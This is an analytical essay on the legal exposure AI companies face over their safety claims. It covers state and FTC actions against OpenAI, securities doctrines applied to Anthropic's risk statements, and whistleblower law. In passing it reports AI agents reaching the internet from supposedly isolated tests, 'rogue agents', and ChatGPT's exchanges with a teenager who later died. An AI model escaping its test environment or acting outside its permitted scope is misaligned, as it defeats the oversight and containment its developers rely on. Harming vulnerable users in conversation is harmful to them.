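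OpenAI's page on parental controls for its chatbot, ChatGPT, described them as "Built with safety in mind". Florida's lawsuit against the company opens with a screenshot of those words, according to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit*. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) rejects that description with "Not so" as its entire first paragraph.

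Parents obviously care about safety, so the dispute would be about what the phrase means. If it means only that the designers thought about safety, it is almost certainly true. But a parent might take it to mean that the controls protect most children. Florida objects that the controls do nothing unless a family links the child's account to a parent's, and that even then parents get alerts only in "limited situations". A court would have to decide whether a reasonable parent would have expected more protection than that.

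Some state officials read their states' consumer laws very broadly. The Texas attorney general argues that he can pursue a deceptive statement even if no consumer relied on it or suffered harm (Bracewell and Syed, 2026, *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos*). On his reading, even old, obscure or subjective statements can break the law if the company's practice differs from them. That would make decoupling illegal whenever a company had described its policies in public. But he brings such cases himself, and judges may not accept his reading.

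### What an investor can sue over

Investors can sue over a false or misleading statement that mattered to the value of their shares. They usually have to prove that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about the truth. People who buy newly listed shares have less to prove, because the company is liable for important errors in its prospectus even if it made them innocently. Anthropic took on that liability when it listed in November.

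Three legal doctrines protect companies from investors' claims. The first is that investors can't base a claim on vague praise, which lawyers call puffery. Anthropic's phrase "responsible AI development" is probably puffery, since no reasonable investor would buy shares because of it. A court might treat it as more than puffery in some contexts, for instance if an executive used it to answer a direct question about whether a safeguard was working.

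In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a pharmacy company that had told investors it believed its contracts were legal. The court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But a company can still be liable if it didn't hold the opinion, if the sentence contained a false fact, or if it left out facts about the basis for the opinion that a reasonable investor would have wanted, such as that it hadn't asked a lawyer.

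Anthropic's October 2025 rating of sabotage risk as "very low, but not fully negligible" is an opinion of this kind. A later catastrophe wouldn't make it unlawful, so a shareholder would do better to ask what Anthropic had checked before giving it. If Anthropic had put in a prospectus its first answer to METR about training pressure, which it corrected after investigating, investors could have complained that they expected it to have investigated already. A long risk report that explains its evidence and doubts is therefore legally safer than a one-line reassurance, which gives companies a good incentive to disclose more.

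In 1995 Congress created the third protection, a safe harbour for statements about the future, such as a company's plans. It protects these statements if the company attaches meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. It also protects statements without such warnings unless the investor proves that the speaker knew they were false.

In July 2026, Anthropic promised that "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections." The safe harbour for statements about the future covers only companies that already file reports with the SEC, and it excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so it didn't cover the promise in July and wouldn't have covered it in the prospectus. An older doctrine developed by judges does apply to new listings, and it gives some protection to predictions with specific warnings. If Anthropic repeats the promise in a later annual report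 with proper warnings, the safe harbour will probably apply, but only to the part about the future. "Maintain" also implies that the protections exist now, and no safe harbour covers a false statement about the present.

The federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states has held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. Anthropic's warning that safeguards may be "inadvertently disabled" seems open to this argument, but a shareholder would struggle to claim that the company hid the missing classifiers, because it had already told the public about them.

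### Florida's case against OpenAI and Altman

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The table lists four of the statements that the Florida Attorney General cites as misleading marketing, with evidence that might help prove that they were misleading.

| Statement | Where it appeared | Evidence that would help Florida |
|---|---|---|
| "Built with safety in mind" | Page on parental controls | Records of how often the controls failed, and who at OpenAI knew |
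| Safety is "core to our mission" | Page on OpenAI's approach to safety | Decisions to launch despite a known danger |
| ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on data science tasks | Blog post, July 2025 | Test results that contradict the claim |
| A "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Altman, on GPT-5 | Perhaps nothing, if the court treats it as puffery |

Florida also complains that OpenAI's advertisements didn't mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes. The advertisements showed it helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business. OpenAI can reply that most people already know ChatGPT makes mistakes and that it displays a notice saying so, but a notice elsewhere doesn't always correct a misleading advertisement.

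Some of Florida's evidence is weaker than it sounds. The state cites a study in which AI assistants misrepresented the news in about 45% of their answers, but that figure covers several assistants, not just ChatGPT. It also cites a study in which people who used AI misdiagnosed medical conditions as often as people who didn't. That result undermines a claim that ChatGPT is a good medical adviser, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone's diagnosis worse.

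The conversations themselves are better evidence. Florida quotes exchanges between ChatGPT and a 16-year-old who later died by suicide, taken from his parents' lawsuit. A family can find such a conversation on a child's phone without OpenAI's permission, but nobody outside a company can read what an unreleased model did in a test. This may be why far more lawsuits concern how chatbots treat users than whether a company rated the risk of sabotage correctly. Even a complete transcript doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused the death, which the court must decide.

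In its complaint, Florida claims personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements. It makes all its other allegations on "information and belief", a standard legal phrase for things the plaintiff thinks it can prove later. If the case proceeds despite OpenAI's early objections, the state will be able to use discovery to demand internal emails and test results and to question employees under oath.

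In *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, theinnovationattorney writes that Florida law makes executives personally liable if they directed a deceptive practice or knowingly allowed it. The state says Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production. It would need documents or witnesses to connect him to particular statements, since a chief executive doesn't write every web page.

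Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, meaning one where the defendant knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive, according to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*. For ten misleading advertisements, the maximum would be $100,000 if a court counted each advertisement as a violation, but $10 billion if it counted each of a million Floridians who saw one. The state also wants an order barring OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* explains. Such an order might matter more than a fine, because OpenAI would risk contempt of court if it repeated the claim without being able to defend it.

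### Texas and eight other states

Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Ken Paxton, the attorney general at the time, said in an announcement printed by The Post Newspaper that OpenAI had marketed itself as safe and reliable while failing to protect Texans.

That announcement lists harms, from mass shootings to the loss of critical thinking skills, in the same order and almost the same words as Florida's complaint. Both go on to blame an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race". States often share legal work, and there is nothing wrong with that, but it means that two states' matching accusations against OpenAI don't necessarily reflect separate investigations.

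On 14 October, eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Iowa had already led 15 states in demanding answers about the attack on Hugging Face (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The new suits cover rogue agents as well as chatbots. According to Arab News, the states accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, and Idaho's complaint blames the company for "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

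The allegation about testing directly concerns self-assessment, and OpenAI's test records would be the best evidence on it. The allegation about civilisation would be much harder to try, because courts have no good way to measure such a threat.

All eight states want financial penalties and changes to OpenAI's safety practices. Arkansas also wants to restrict advanced AI testing and the development of self-improving models until OpenAI has better safeguards, according to TheWrap. Some plaintiffs want the deletion of data that OpenAI allegedly collected unlawfully from minors, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

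OpenAI responded to the states' lawsuits by saying that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack, and that no system can be perfect. In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), it said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections, and many of the allegations may concern earlier versions. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, reported a week before the suits that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

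OpenAI also said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. Laura Zimmerman of Common Sense Media questioned whether the company knows which users are teenagers, since ChatGPT often failed to identify them in her organisation's tests. An average also hides the children most at risk. If 95 teenagers use ChatGPT for five minutes a day and five use it for three hours, the average is still under 14 minutes.

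The states' claims that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing users to serious risks were still allegations when Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) described the eight cases on 4 December. The attorneys general have political interests as well as legal ones, and all but Arizona's are Republicans. But similar cases have changed companies' conduct before. In August, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures and an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. The settlement also ended a trial, which stopped more evidence about Meta from coming out in court.

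### The FTC's subpoenas

On the same day as the eight suits, the FTC sent civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation had begun in the summer, and an FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). In each demand, which is more than 50 pages long, the FTC asks for marketing materials and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. Her unnamed source said the FTC also planned to make top executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations.

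With a company's marketing and its incident records, the FTC could compare what the company said with what it knew at the time. For example, it could find out who wrote OpenAI's July statement that its tests were highly isolated, and whether they knew that colleagues had seen agents reach the internet in May. To win a consumer case, the FTC would also have to show that the statement was likely to affect customers' decisions. It might well matter to a bank choosing an AI supplier, but probably not to somebody using ChatGPT to plan a holiday.

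The FTC can issue a subpoena without accusing a company of wrongdoing, and it can close an investigation without bringing a case. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which oversees AI companies. Anthropic has been in court against the same administration. If the FTC brings a case, the documents it produces will be the right basis for judging it.

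### When former staff could not speak

Employees know things that their companies haven't published, but a company can make it expensive for them to talk. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. People who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and people who signed couldn't mention the promise. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he believed it would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

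OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released former employees from the promise. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and had his signature on them. He may have signed them without reading them closely, in which case outsiders can infer very little from his signature about what he had checked.

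While the agreements were in force, outsiders could learn almost nothing from the silence of former employees, who would have kept quiet whether they thought OpenAI was careful or reckless.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI. They wanted companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to set up anonymous channels for raising concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to let staff go public if those channels failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough because those laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

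When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that they weren't sure when they would reach their safety bar for releases and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits that reply, but it is little evidence of how the company behaved in the two years between.

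Kokotajlo later said that about half of OpenAI's roughly 30 researchers working on the safety of very advanced AI had left, and that a "chilling effect" had made it harder for staff to publish on the risks of such AI. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*, he described the departures as people "individually giving up", but he didn't give each person's reasons. Leike and another leading researcher, John Schulman, went to Anthropic, which benefits if customers think OpenAI is careless. Kokotajlo's criticism is less open to suspicion of self-interest, and so more convincing in that respect, because he was willing to give up a great deal to be free to make it.

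### Executives' candour under oath

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now controls a competitor, sued the company, arguing that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. The jury therefore didn't have to decide whether ChatGPT was safe, but the case revealed evidence that nobody had meant to publish.

In May 2026, Brockman had to read to the jury from his diary. Florida's complaint quotes entries from 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit, including "Making the money for us sounds great and all". The diary is good evidence of what Brockman was thinking at the time, because he wasn't writing to impress anybody. It is weaker evidence of what he decided, since people also use diaries to try out ideas they later reject. It is not direct evidence about safety tests nine years later.

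Ilya Sutskever's testimony is more relevant to executives' candour. In an October 2025 deposition for the same case, he confirmed writing a long memo to OpenAI's independent directors before they briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023. In it, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He testified that most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and that he hadn't checked some of its claims with the people involved.

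Sutskever testified under oath about what he had believed, which made lying risky, but some of those beliefs were based on what a colleague had told him rather than on first-hand knowledge. He and Murati have since founded AI companies that compete with OpenAI, although Sutskever wrote the memo before he left.

After Altman returned, OpenAI's board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm concluded that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal and that the directors hadn't acted because of concerns about product safety. These findings are a serious objection to using the memo as evidence about OpenAI's safety claims. But the review is another case of an institution arranging its own assessment, since OpenAI chose and paid the reviewers and published only a summary.

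Florida also relies on a board member's harsher remark about Altman, taken from a magazine article. The complaint doesn't name the speaker, who wasn't under oath, so the remark is weaker evidence than Sutskever's testimony even though it appears in a court document. A lawyer could strengthen the evidence by finding the board member and asking for specific occasions and records.

Discovery has limits too. Judges often let companies keep commercial secrets under seal, and a settlement can end a case before anyone reads the documents in open court. Lawyers also ask for what their case needs, so Musk's lawyers wanted to know about money and promises and had much less reason to ask whether OpenAI's biology tests were sound.

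### Three dismissals and the law on whistleblowers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who had worked on monitoring its models. In a public letter on 8 October, they said the dismissals were chilling OpenAI's open culture and might be used to justify ending its work with independent auditors. Balesni wrote that he believed they had lost their jobs for putting safety above OpenAI's near-term interests, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*.

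OpenAI replied that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information and that it doesn't fire people for raising concerns. It also said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*), but it gave no details. It promised to go ahead with embedding outside assessors.

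Each side would probably have said much the same whether or not it was right, so the points where their accounts overlap are more useful. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. So the dispute seems to be at least partly about what an employee may tell an outside investigator. The messages and OpenAI's rules could largely settle it, but the public hasn't seen either in full.

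California's SB 53 has protected some whistleblowers since January 2026. A frontier developer may not punish an employee for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The report must go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

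The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The three researchers may well have qualified, but a contractor who noticed that Claude was answering questions about biological weapons would not. An older California law protects any employee who tells the government or a manager about something they reasonably believe is illegal. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own safety framework, so the older law probably protects a programmer who reports skipped tests. Someone who reports that the framework itself is too weak may have no protection, since a weak framework can be legal.

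Federal securities law protects people who report that a company is deceiving investors. Companies may not use confidentiality agreements to stop anyone from going to the SEC. If a case leads to penalties above $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects. Anthropic's employees gained further protection against retaliation when the company listed its shares. A researcher who thinks a risk rating is wrong could use these rules only if the error might have misled investors.

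None of these American laws clearly protects an employee who reports a concern to an outside evaluator such as METR instead of an official or a manager. Evaluators would often understand a technical warning faster than a prosecutor, but under SB 53 a researcher who wants protection has to explain it to the prosecutor first.
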